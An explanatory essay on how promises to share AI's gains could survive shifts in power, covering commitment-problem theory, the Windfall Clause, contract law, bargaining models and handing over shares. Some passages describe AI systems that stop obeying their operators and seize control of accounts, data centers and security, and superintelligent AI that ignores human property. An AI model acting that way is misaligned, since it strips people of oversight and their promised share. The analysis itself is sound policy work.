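# How to make promises to share the gains of AI outlast a shift in power

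## What a benefit-sharing promise is and what can break it

Advanced AI may make a small number of companies and states very rich, and several of them have said that other people should have part of the wealth. Researchers call the wider subject AI benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines it as efforts to widen and speed up international access to AI's economic and other benefits. The paper describes three ways a country or company can do this: sharing the resources used to build AI (such as computing power and data), opening access to finished systems, and passing on part of the money.

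In the United States, sharing the gains of AI has become an ordinary political issue. In August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) listed policy frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, and White House discussions of government stakes in AI firms. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) had reported in July on very preliminary talks about a government stake in OpenAI.

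### Promise, tax, gift and forecast

A benefit-sharing commitment is a promise made now to give others a set part of the future gains from AI. It specifies who will pay, who will receive, how large the part is and when it is due. If any of these is missing, nobody can tell whether the maker has kept its word, and much of what AI companies have published leaves at least one out. "Broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter, as Dennis and colleagues note, and Google DeepMind's mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone. These aims may be sincere, but they don't set an amount or a due date. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its contents as policy ideas, which also don't create a debt.

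A tax differs from a promise because it needs no consent. The state sets the rate, collects the money by law, and may later raise or repeal the tax without going back on its word. The Sanders bill counts as a tax because the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes its transfer of company shares as an excise tax. The stakes that President Trump was discussing in June would be voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). A government can also combine a tax with a promise by taxing AI companies and pledging the revenue to its citizens. The pledge is then a benefit-sharing commitment, and a later government could quietly drop the payments while still collecting the tax.

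A gift is complete once the giver hands it over. The giver owes nothing more and so has no promise to break, although someone stronger may still take the gift away. A company that donates each year as it sees fit is making a series of gifts, so it breaks no promise when it stops.

The forecast is the easiest of the three to mistake for a commitment. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) quotes Trump saying in the Oval Office that "the public will become very rich", but he named no payer and no amount. Forecasts of general prosperity usually rely on markets to spread the gains. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes this passive spread through trade from deliberate mechanisms such as the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. Dennis and colleagues concede that sharing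 schemes may be redundant if AI's gains will reach most people anyway, which is a serious objection to the whole enterprise. They observe that people in most countries can already use the leading chatbots. But they also cite work suggesting that rich countries may gain more, or sooner, and poorer countries often lack the computers and reliable internet access that AI requires. Nobody knows yet which effect will dominate. Even if the forecast comes true, a company might still default on its pledge.

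One example can stand for all the proposed ways to share the gains. Suppose a leading AI company promises to give a tenth of its profits every year to everyone on Earth. If it earns $10 billion in the year of the announcement, it owes $1 billion, or about 12 cents for each of roughly eight billion people. If its profits then grow a hundredfold, to $1 trillion, it owes $100 billion a year, which is still only about $12 per person. No single recipient would hire a lawyer over $12, but the company could save $100 billion a year by finding a way out of the promise.

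### Why a sincere promise may not hold

Political scientists worked out the underlying difficulty, the commitment problem, to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to hold his fire. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how time makes this worse. A party that is weak now but expects to become strong must appease its stronger rival by promising it a share of future gains. Once the weak party has become strong, it can do better by keeping that share. The rival foresees this and may use its strength while it still has it. The bargain can fail even if neither side is greedy or deceitful and, in Fearon's account, even if they understand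 each other's motives perfectly, because one party will later have an incentive to go back on the deal.

Powell's model also implies a limit on what a rising party can credibly promise. Let *B* be the value of everything there is to divide from the next period onwards, and *M* the part that the rising party will by then be able to secure by using its power. It can credibly promise at most *B* − *M*, because it would never settle for less than it could take. In the running example, taking one year at a time, suppose that breaking the promise would at first cost the company $2 billion a year in fines, legal fees and lost customers. Keeping it costs $1 billion, so the company pays. After profits grow a hundredfold to $1 trillion, keeping the promise costs $100 billion. Suppose the penalty has grown tenfold, to $20 billion. The company could then break the promise and still have $980 billion,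 so the most it can credibly promise is $20 billion, or 2% of profits. It would keep a promise of one fiftieth but break a promise of one tenth, even if it had meant both equally.

This arithmetic assumes the company cares only about money. Real owners may value keeping their word, and some would pay the $100 billion to do so. That is a reason to hope, but it depends on who owns the company, which changes over time.

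The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows between one round and the next by more than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. A slower shift lets them adjust the terms as they go. A company whose profits rose a hundredfold over a century would go through many changes of government and many renegotiations, but it might go through only one or two if the same growth took five years.

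A weak promise also does harm before it falls due. Fearon suggests that Russian leaders before 1914 might have wanted to commit to restraint in the Balkans, to give Austria and Germany less reason to attack early, but the deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. People who expect an AI company to break its promise likewise have a reason to tax it, break it up or nationalize it while they still can. The stakes are higher between states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the race for artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state gets there. An AI company therefore has its own interest in making a promise that would hold, because others would then have less reason to move against it first.

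### Five power shifts

A power shift is a change in who can coerce, outspend or replace whom, after someone has made a promise. A commitment is durable against a given shift if the beneficiaries would still receive what they were promised, on the promised terms, even if the party now in control would rather not keep the promise. The terms matter because, as Dennis and colleagues warn, powerful actors could use benefit sharing to press weaker ones into policies against their interests. A company that paid its promised tenth only to countries that dropped their lawsuits against it would still be breaking its promise.

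A promise is durable only relative to a particular shift in power, and many promises fail without any shift. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that countries supplying genetic material for medical research usually don't receive the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products, despite several international agreements. The parties to those agreements were unequal from the start, so the cases are a warning about weak promises in general. We can learn less from them about what happens when a promise was adequate when it was made but its opponents later gain power.

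The most ordinary shift in power is a new government or new management. Suppose the founders of our AI company retire, an investor buys control, and the new board regards the promised tenth as a predecessor's whim. The courts, the laws and the company's legal identity have not changed, so a binding contract would still hold the company to the promise, but a press release would not. Governments have more freedom than companies to abandon a promise, because a legislature can usually repeal what an earlier one enacted. Powell mentions the inability of one Congress to bind another as a source of commitment problems inside a state.

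A change of regime is more serious, because it replaces the rules as well as the rulers. Even if the company had paid its tenth into a fund in a stable country for several years, a junta could seize power there, dismiss the judges and take the money. The junta would then have broken the company's promise, though the company may have wanted to pay all along. Powell's model covers coups and civil wars as well as wars between states, since each is a way for a faction to grab a share of the wealth while it can.

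In the third shift, the government stays in place but the company outgrows it. The company can outspend anyone who sues and move its profits elsewhere, and a government whose hospitals and tax offices run on its systems will be reluctant to enforce a judgment against it. Eight large technology companies, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Alphabet, already make up more than 40% of the total value of the S&P 500, according to the Congressional Research Service. That figure measures market value and doesn't prove that the companies could defy a court, but it does suggest that many savers would lose money if a ruling badly damaged one of them. Public ownership could make a government more reluctant to enforce a judgment. Axios calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that such a stake would give a government a financial incentive to help the company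 grow.

A state may also gain overwhelming power, meaning that no rival or coalition can do it serious harm. Some writers call this a decisive strategic advantage. In the example, the government of the company's home country takes over its AI systems, uses them to outclass every other military, and keeps the foreigners' share of the tenth. Historical cases all involve smaller advantages. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad. Fearon puts much of the refusal down to a belief that Stalin would use the islands to press for more. No Soviet assurance could have ruled that out. The war that followed did serious harm to both countries, even though the Soviet Union was much stronger. A state with overwhelming power would not be deterred by the prospect of such harm.

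Last, AI systems might hold the power themselves. The company's directors could still vote to pay the tenth, but the systems that run its accounts, data centers and security would no longer follow their instructions. The money would then not move, even if every human party to the promise were willing to honor it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists trouble in forming credible commitments among the things that can block mutual gains, both between AI systems and between AI systems and people. Bargaining with such systems after they hold power would thus face the same commitment problem, with no obvious third party to enforce a deal.

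### Three questions for every device

Lawyers, economists and engineers have proposed many ways to make such promises hold, including trusts, treaties and computer code, and the same three questions apply to each.

In the bare version of the example, many people must act for the promise to be kept. The board has to approve the payment, accountants have to work out the profit, which is easy to understate, and a bank has to send the money. Somebody must know who the eight billion recipients are and how to reach them. If the company refuses to pay, a court must order it to, and officials must find assets to seize. A device may shorten this list or move a task from the company to someone with less reason to shirk it.

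*Can the stronger party coerce, replace or do without them?* The company hires its own accountants and can replace them, and it can change banks. It cannot replace a judge, but it can keep its assets outside the judge's jurisdiction. AI makes doing without people the most pressing of these possibilities. Workers and customers have leverage over a company because it needs them, and a strike does not hurt a company that no longer needs the strikers' work. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that as machines create more of the value and labor less, wealth will mostly go to whoever owns the machines.

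How well the promise holds depends partly on what the beneficiaries already have before the shift. In the bare version, they have only a sentence in an announcement. If the company had handed over a tenth of its shares at the outset, breaking the promise would mean taking something away from the new owners, which is usually harder and more visible than failing to send a payment. Fearon's analysis supports this idea. He argues that a rising state can have good reason to give away or limit some sources of its new strength, because doing so may avert an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains, as an example. His condition is that the parties can transfer the sources of power *reliably*. Eight billion people with a tenth of the shares would own a claim on the profits, but the company would still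 control the data centers and possibly the register of shareholders.

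## The argument that nothing binds an overwhelming power

A skeptic could agree that handing over shares is better than announcing a payment but doubt that it matters much, because ownership depends on someone's willingness to defend it. *On owning galaxies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes property rights as entries in government databases and argues that they always rest on some level of violence and power. If that is right, shareholders, trust beneficiaries and parties to a treaty would all lose their protection as soon as someone became strong enough to ignore the states that enforce their rights.

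The skeptic's argument has four premises:

1. An outside enforcer can bind a party only by imposing a cost greater than what that party gains from breaking its promise.
2. Nobody can impose such a cost on a party with overwhelming power.
3. That party gains by not sharing.
4. It acts on that gain as if it had a single will.

If all four are true, the party will not share. Anyone who thinks a benefit-sharing promise could outlast overwhelming power has to reject at least one of them.

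### What it takes to bind someone

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models enforcement as a short game. An AI system that cares nothing for people wants zinc, which people own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. It does best if it steals and goes unpunished, next best if it buys, and worst if it steals and is punished. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it, which would harm them too. They punish it only if doing so harms them less than putting up with the theft. The AI system can work this out in advance, so it buys if it expects punishment and steals if it doesn't.

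The first premise requires the penalty to outweigh the gain. The game adds a second condition, that somebody must find the penalty worth imposing. Our AI company's promise of a tenth of its profits already had trouble meeting that condition, since nobody would go to court over $12.

Growth also makes it harder to keep the penalty large enough, as it did when the company's profits outgrew the penalty for default. Patell and Guest (2026) face the same problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. The penalty for breaking that promise would have to exceed what even an aggressive government expected to gain from dominance.

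A weaker party also has leverage if the stronger one needs it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain between people and an AI population that doesn't care about them. People can keep a share for two reasons: the AI needs what they supply, and they can do damage if talks fail. The largest share the AI would concede is the sum of what it would lose without their contribution and what they could destroy, each measured as a fraction of the most it could produce. If it would lose 30% of that output without people, and they could destroy another 10%, it would give up as much as 40% of the resources to avoid conflict. Once it no longer needs people, it would concede at most 10%. If its output then grows a hundredfold while the damage people can do stays the same, that limit falls to 0.1%. Mohseni notes that the model also applies if AI remains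 a tool, with whoever controls it as the stronger party.

So the skeptic needs to widen the first premise to include dependence, but can do this easily. If a party still needed other people's chips or labor, those people could hurt it by refusing to supply them, and it would not yet have overwhelming power.

### Keeping anyone from becoming that strong

The second premise is true by definition of a party that already has overwhelming power, but people can dispute whether any party will gain it. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could give a state that much power, because the state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to below a disastrous level.

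*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how a country could gain overwhelming power through faster economic growth rather than military strength. If AI can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labor, which produces more output, and its growth rate rises with its size. A country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could then keep outgrowing the rest without attacking anyone. The United States has about a quarter today, but a lead in AI might take it past half. The main obstacle is that rivals can copy new technology more cheaply than the leader can invent it, by buying it, stealing it or taking it apart, so the leader would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad.

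*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates two competing economies thousands of times under different assumptions, with similarly divided results. In some runs, the spread of technology wears down the early lead. In others, better AI, wider use and reinvested profits reinforce one another until a modest lead becomes extreme dominance.

Rivals might therefore try to keep the second premise false. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse proposes that two great powers agree to grow in step, roughly keeping their initial balance, and that each retaliate against small breaches by the other. This could work only if each side can see the other's resources and capabilities well enough, growth is balanced so that no single breach can be decisive, and both sides care enough about the future to value continued cooperation over a quick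 gain.

Standard game theory shows how the conditions fit together. Let *g* be the one-time gain from a breach, *c* the value of each later round if cooperation continues, and *d* the value of each later round if it collapses. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a side values a payoff one round away compared with the same payoff now. Keeping the deal pays as long as

*g* ≤ (*c* − *d*) × *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

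With *c* = 10, *d* = 6 and *δ* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 36, so a breach that gains 20 isn't worth it. But if the breach brings dominance, the rival can no longer punish it. Later rounds are then worth more to the cheat than cooperation was, so *d* exceeds *c* and the right-hand side is negative. Patience no longer protects the deal, because a patient cheat values the long period of dominance that follows the breach.

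Parts of this have precedents. The SALT and START nuclear treaties relied on satellites and inspections to make each side's weapons visible, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses so that both sides stayed vulnerable. Threats to disable a rival's hardware might play a similar role with AI. But missiles are easier to count than advances in software. Forethought concedes that a country might amass the decisive technologies in secret. Patell and Guest explain that to rule this out, a rival would need to know that no highly capable AI system existed beyond the ones it had been shown, which might mean tracking large amounts of the other country's computing power.

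AI may also make secrets easier to keep. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks and spying to fall sharply once AI systems replace the people who know the secrets. A rival might then miss the small breaches it could have punished and discover the cheating only after it had become decisive. Growth in step looks most promising for things that are hard to hide, such as power plants and large data centers, and least promising for discoveries that let a country do more with the machines it already has.

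Even a stable balance would protect the rivals more than anyone else. Mohseni shows that a party has leverage when it controls something the stronger party can't get elsewhere. Two powers that hold each other in check could still agree to give other countries nothing.

### When sharing is cheap

Suppose AI makes the world economy 10,000 times larger. A thousandth of that economy would be ten times the size of today's, enough to give everyone now alive ten times today's average income. Whoever held overwhelming power could give that away and keep 99.9%. If the third premise is true at all in such a world, the gain from not sharing looks very small in proportion.

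But a party's ability to share easily is a poor predictor of whether it will. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes superintelligent AI that encloses the Sun to capture its energy. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up less than a billionth of that energy. Similarly, Bernard Arnault could easily give someone $77 of his $170 billion, but he won't unless he has some reason to want to.

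The analogy makes the logic clear, but foreign aid is better evidence of how the powerful usually behave. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to work toward giving 0.7% of national output in aid, and most have never reached that target. Nearly all give something, however, so the record suggests that the rich will share a little when it is cheap, but often less than the agreed amount.

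Mohseni works out how much a powerful party would have to care about other people before it shared with them. Let *α* be the weight it places on their welfare, with 1 − *α* left for its own goals. Let *x* be the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI, and *b* their welfare at that point. Finally, let *κ* be how much the powerful party could achieve for itself with each unit of resources. Once it has no need of people and no fear of them, it will leave them that share only if

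*α* ≥ *κx* / (*κx* + *b*).

Growth has two opposing effects on this requirement. As technology improves, people can live well on a smaller share, so *x* falls, but the powerful party can also do more with each unit, so *κ* rises. If *x* falls a hundredfold while *κ* rises a hundredfold, the requirement is unchanged. If *κ* rises faster than *x* falls, without limit, *α* has to approach 1, so the party must care about almost nothing except other people's welfare. The argument that sharing is cheap is therefore much stronger for a party whose wants have a limit. A ruler who wants palaces and security might run out of uses for money, but one who wants to settle as many stars as possible would not.

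Selfishness can also produce some restraint. Thompson points out that a ruler who expects to live off people's output for a long time will take only part of it, because people who lose everything stop producing. A party that wants goods people haven't made yet can't steal them, and may have to pay in advance. Both reasons apply only while people make something the powerful party wants. They also wouldn't lead it to keep a promise, because it would leave people just enough to keep them productive, which could be far less than it promised.

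Even among several strong parties, one could break its promises to the weak without losing its reputation for honesty, because the others may not care how it treats the weak. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking a hen's eggs. AI systems could likewise respect one another's property while ignoring ours.

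### The people and machines that carry out orders

The fourth premise treats a company or a state as if it were one person. To stop the payments, people have to draft the order, move the money, and guard the building if a crowd gathers, and any of them might refuse. Even a country trying to outgrow the world would have to overcome opposition from its own companies, which compete to sell to foreigners, and from the many citizens who would dislike making other democracies poorer.

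Governments can increase the number of people who might object. Patell and Guest suggest strengthening Congress's say over the use of force, but they also find gaps that AI could widen. A 2014 bill, for example, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack by AI systems might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

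AI threatens this defense because an order that once needed thousands of willing people may come to need none. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes a small group that stages a coup and has obedient AI systems run the government and much of the economy. The AI systems would then have to be the ones to refuse. According to Patell and Guest, nobody knows how to make them do so reliably. Users often get AI systems to do what their developers meant to prevent, and a system that won't help with a forbidden task might still help build a successor that will. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* is more hopeful and thinks property rights might survive if AI systems keep following their written specifications in the spirit their developers intended. A great deal would then depend on how those specifications are worded and who controls changes to them.

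Mohseni replies to such proposals that a law needs an enforcer if it is to bind after people have lost their leverage, and that this enforcer will be either another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself. The beneficiaries would then depend on the goals built into that enforcer. This is a fair point, but it doesn't make the fourth premise true, because a machine that refuses an order is another way in which the powerful party lacks a single will.

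Divisions within the powerful party don't always help the beneficiaries, since new management may care less about the promise than the old management did. Patell and Guest add that even the same people may come to want different things as they get closer to dominance.

Each kind of device amounts to a bet against one or more of these premises:

| Device | Premise it disputes | The bet |
|---|---|---|
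| Enforceable contracts and treaties | 2 | Someone will still be able to punish a breach |
| Spread custody of assets, or control over machines | 2 | Others will still hold something the stronger party needs |
| Wide ownership and shared property rules | 3 | The powerful party would lose by breaking the rules |
| Trusts and constitutional clauses | 4 | Trustees, judges or officials will refuse to go along |
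| Smart contracts | 4 | A program will pay without waiting for the promiser's consent |
| Obligations built into AI systems | 4 | The machines will refuse |

Shares handed over in advance are partly like trusts and partly like wide ownership. The company would need other people's help to take the shares back, and trying to do so might frighten its remaining investors.

### Why deals have to come early

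The parties would have to agree to most of these devices, and they have more reason to agree while nobody knows who will end up with the most power. Similarly, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy agreed before lightning strikes the house, but not from one agreed afterward.

Forethought illustrates this with made-up numbers for the United States and China. Each controls 10 units of resources now. One of them will gain overwhelming power and control 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1, and each has a 50% chance of winning. Both have logarithmic utility, which means that each tenfold increase is worth the same to them, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, so the gamble has an expected value of

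0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.

A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2, because 100 is 10². Each side should therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble, and an even split would give it 5,000, fifty times as much. The gamble's average payoff is also about 5,000 units, so by splitting, each side gives up almost nothing on average and avoids the risk of ending up with 1.

The terms change as one side pulls ahead. If the United States has a probability *p* of winning, the gamble is worth 4*p* to it, the same as a guaranteed 10⁴ᵖ units. Half the total, 5,000 units, is worth about 3.70. The United States will therefore accept an even split only if 4*p* is no more than 3.70, which means a *p* of at most about 92%. China's chance is 1 − *p*, so by the same reasoning it will accept only if *p* is at least about 8%. Beyond those limits the leader would rather take its chances than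 split evenly. Some unequal deal would still suit both sides, but there is less and less to bargain over:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept (units) | Least the other side would accept (units) | Left to bargain over (units) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Waiting shrinks the expected gain from a deal even when one side is already ahead. Suppose the leader's chance is 80%, which leaves 8,409 units to bargain over, and next year's news is equally likely to move that chance to 90% or 70%. The amount left would be 6,016 or 9,353, an average of about 7,685. The leader might still be tempted to hold out for a stronger position, but the other side can offer it part of the 724 units that the two sides would together lose on average by waiting.

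All this depends on how the two sides value resources and on their agreeing about the odds. If every extra unit mattered equally to them, neither would gain from an even split. If each believed it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, so no split could satisfy both. Rival governments could well both be that confident.

Signing early also doesn't ensure that the winner will share. Suppose a power that holds 5,000 units under the deal can try to seize the rest, ending up with 10,000 if it succeeds or 1 if it fails. On the same logarithmic scale, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 92%. A rival could therefore protect the deal without matching the power's strength, by keeping roughly an 8% chance of making the attempt fail. Growth in step could meet that target much more easily than it could maintain full equality.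 A power that valued every unit equally would break the deal once its chance of success passed one half, and a power certain of success would break it under either valuation.

There are other reasons to act early. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower gains much more by intervening while the leader is only slightly ahead than by trying to stop it once it is far ahead. Patell and Guest add that uncertainty makes reassurance easier, because rivals who doubt that overwhelming power is possible, or that the United States would get it and abuse it, need less convincing not to launch a preventive attack.

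Most of the people our AI company promised a tenth of its profits are in a weaker position than either power in the example. They have no chance of dominating anyone that they could offer to give up in return for a share. But through their governments and their work, they have some ability to tax AI companies, regulate them or halt what they are building. Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while people can still halt development, because the terms of any later device would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

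## Promises to pay and shares handed over in advance

A company that wants to bind itself early can sign a contract to pay money later, or it can hand over property now, such as a tenth of its shares. It is harder to take back shares than to withhold a payment, and courts treat a promise to pay very differently from shares already handed over.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known contract of this kind is the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies commit early to donating a large part of any extremely large profits, and a longer report followed in 2020. They mean profits that a company could not earn without a breakthrough in AI that transforms the economy. The trigger compares the company's profits with gross world product, the total output of the world economy, so inflation and ordinary growth don't set it off. The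 rates work like income tax brackets, each applying only to the profits that fall within it:

| Profits as a share of world output | Part of the profits in this bracket that the company owes |
|---|---:|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion (about $24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

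Smaller winners would owe much less. If our AI company earned $1 trillion in a world economy of $120 trillion, it would owe about $8.8 billion under the clause, compared with $100 billion under its promise of a flat tenth. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small payments to come before the large ones partly so that others could see whether the company pays while little is at stake. This is a weak test, since a company may pay $9 billion and still balk at $488 billion.

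Companies might sign a promise to share a windfall because they are unlikely to have one. Assuming a 1% chance of a windfall by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost today at about $650 million, some 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. The low probability also helps make signing lawful. Directors of American companies must act in the company's interests, and courts judge a commitment by its expected cost when it was made. For example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them, but that doesn't make the 2005 decision reckless.

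The 2019 paper describes distributors who would spend the money but doesn't name anyone who could sue for it. Under an ordinary contract, the other party could sue, and that party would most likely be a fund created to receive the donations. The eight billion beneficiaries would then depend on the fund having the will and the money to take the company to court. No company is publicly known to have signed a binding version.

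### What a court could order

Under English law, such a fund might find it hard to collect. If the company has already made its windfall and keeps the money, the fund has a fairly easy case, because the debt is due and appears in the accounts. A company with good lawyers would break the contract sooner, perhaps by selling the technology shortly before it becomes profitable. The fund would then have to sue for payments it might have received years later.

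A court that awards damages tries to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. When that depends on events that never happened, the judge estimates how likely they were, but disregards a chance that is no more than "remote speculation" (*Parabola Investments v Browallia*, Court of Appeal, 2010). The fund would therefore have to persuade a judge that one company had been on its way to earning more than 1% of world output. Judges would probably find that easier to believe in 2026 than in 2019, but the fund would still need to prove it from technical records that the company controls. The company could also argue that its directors could lawfully agree to the clause because a windfall was so improbable when they signed, and that the court should award very little for the same reason.

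The fund might prefer an order for specific performance, which makes the company do what it promised. English judges grant such orders at their discretion and usually refuse when money would be adequate compensation, so an order is harder to get for a promise to pay money. They also won't grant one if the fund gave nothing in return for the promise, even if the company made the promise in a formal deed. A careful drafter would therefore have the fund give something of real value in exchange.

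A sale to an innocent buyer is harder to guard against. Suppose the owners of our AI company privately believe that one of its divisions has an 80% chance of making the breakthrough. They have the company sell that division for shares in a second company, which never signed the clause, and then distribute those shares among themselves. They keep most of the potential gain, but the promise binds only the first company, which will never have a windfall. A court won't force the company to break its contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so the fund can only seek damages and must argue again about whether its loss is remote speculation.

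Courts can deal with cruder attempts to escape a promise. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man who had agreed to sell some land transferred it to a company he controlled, and the court ordered him and the company to complete the sale. English courts can also reverse some sales meant to cheat creditors, but only if the seller received far less than the property was worth. The fund could hardly show that a division was sold for far less than its worth if nobody else believed in its prospects.

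Better drafting would help a little. The contract could let a panel of experts set any damages, although the company would press for experts who doubt that a windfall is near. It could also record that both sides agree a windfall is not remote speculation. But a judge might strike that out as a penalty. The Supreme Court held in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015) that English courts won't enforce terms that burden the party in breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. Other common-law countries calculate damages in broadly similar ways, so moving the contract to one of them wouldn't obviously solve the problem.

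### When breaking the contract pays

Economists call a breach of contract efficient when it costs less to break the contract and pay damages than to perform it. Suppose our company owes $100 billion this year. Its lawyers think there is a 30% chance that a court will make it pay, and the case would cost $1 billion to fight. In expectation, a breach costs

0.3 × $100 billion + $1 billion = $31 billion,

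which is $69 billion less than keeping the promise. A company that cared only about money would pay up only if its chance of losing in court were at least 99%.

Promising a smaller sum does less to prevent a breach than it would if the penalty were fixed, because damages shrink along with the debt. A company with a 30% chance of losing in court and $1 billion in legal costs would honor only debts below about $1.4 billion, because only then would the legal costs exceed what it could expect to save by not paying. A court could restore the incentive to pay by ordering a company that loses to pay 3.3 times what it owed, but if the contract itself required this, courts would probably refuse to enforce the term as a penalty.

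The calculation leaves out the anger of employees, customers and politicians, which might cost a company more than $69 billion. It also treats the 30% as fixed, though the company can spend money to reduce it. Finding a loophole would be worth nearly $100 billion a year to the company. The people who drafted the clause had to anticipate every loophole while the windfall was still remote, on a budget of perhaps $10 million, about one ten-thousandth as much. Courts have little experience with a mismatch that large.

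In the "McLibel" case, which began in 1990, McDonald's reportedly spent millions suing two campaigners over a leaflet, while the campaigners spent about £30,000 over ten years. Even that mismatch was well under a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, but the judge accepted some of their criticisms of the company, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair. So the side with more money doesn't win on every point, and extra spending on lawyers presumably achieves less and less. Much depends on whether the contract has a weak spot that lawyers can exploit. "Profit" is an obvious one, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry about strategic accounting as well as contractual loopholes. They concede that the clause alone probably can't deal with a company that openly flouts it.

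### Joining, staying and paying

Companies might still have selfish reasons to sign a windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an existing model of a race between AI developers. Each company chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the fastest wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

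Let *Δ* be the leader's advantage in capability over the next company. Let *e*, a number from 0 to 1, be how bad a company considers a rival's victory compared with disaster. If every company knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. Companies that hate losing take more risks, and a leader with a bigger advantage can afford to be more careful. Now suppose that they all pledge a part *τ* of the winnings to good causes, and let *d* be how bad they consider such a donation compared with disaster. Winning and losing become more alike, which has the same effect on safety as multiplying *e* by

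(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*).

With *Δ* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader is 40% safe without a clause. If the companies pledge half the winnings and *d* is 0.3, the multiplier is about 0.59 and safety rises to 68%. The clause reduces the value of a safe win to the leader from 1 to 0.85, because half the prize goes to causes the leader values less than its own profits. But a safe win is now much more likely, so the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.58, and the runner-up's rises from 0.20 to 0.41.

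Both companies would therefore sign if the clause took effect only once all competitors had joined. In the model, companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, because there is more risk to remove. In a typical race between two companies that don't yet know who leads, both would pledge the entire prize if *d* were at most about 0.4.

Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. An important exception is the company furthest ahead, which is the most likely to want out because it is the surest to win. If the leader's advantage in the example were 0.45 instead of 0.2, the leader would be 90% safe with no clause, an outcome worth 0.90 to it. Staying in the clause would make the leader fully safe, but that outcome would be worth only 0.85.

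A company might also stay in the pledge until the end of the race and then refuse to pay. Once it has won without a disaster, the pledge makes it no safer, and in the example the winner keeps 0.85 if it pays and 1 if it refuses. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might even have the power to disrupt legal proceedings. They argue that the gains from a safer race give companies a strong incentive to look for credible ways to bind themselves. Handing over shares before the race is decided may be one such way.

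### What shares protect against

Suppose our AI company issues new shares to a fund today, enough to give it a tenth of the total. Because the fund already owns the shares, it never has to sue for them or prove what the company would have earned. A change of management doesn't affect its ownership. Even an unfulfilled agreement to issue shares is safer than an unfulfilled promise of cash, because English courts are more willing to order a company to deliver shares they regard as having no substitute on the market, such as those in private companies. A listed company could improve the fund's chances of getting such an order by creating a special class of shares that nobody can buy elsewhere.

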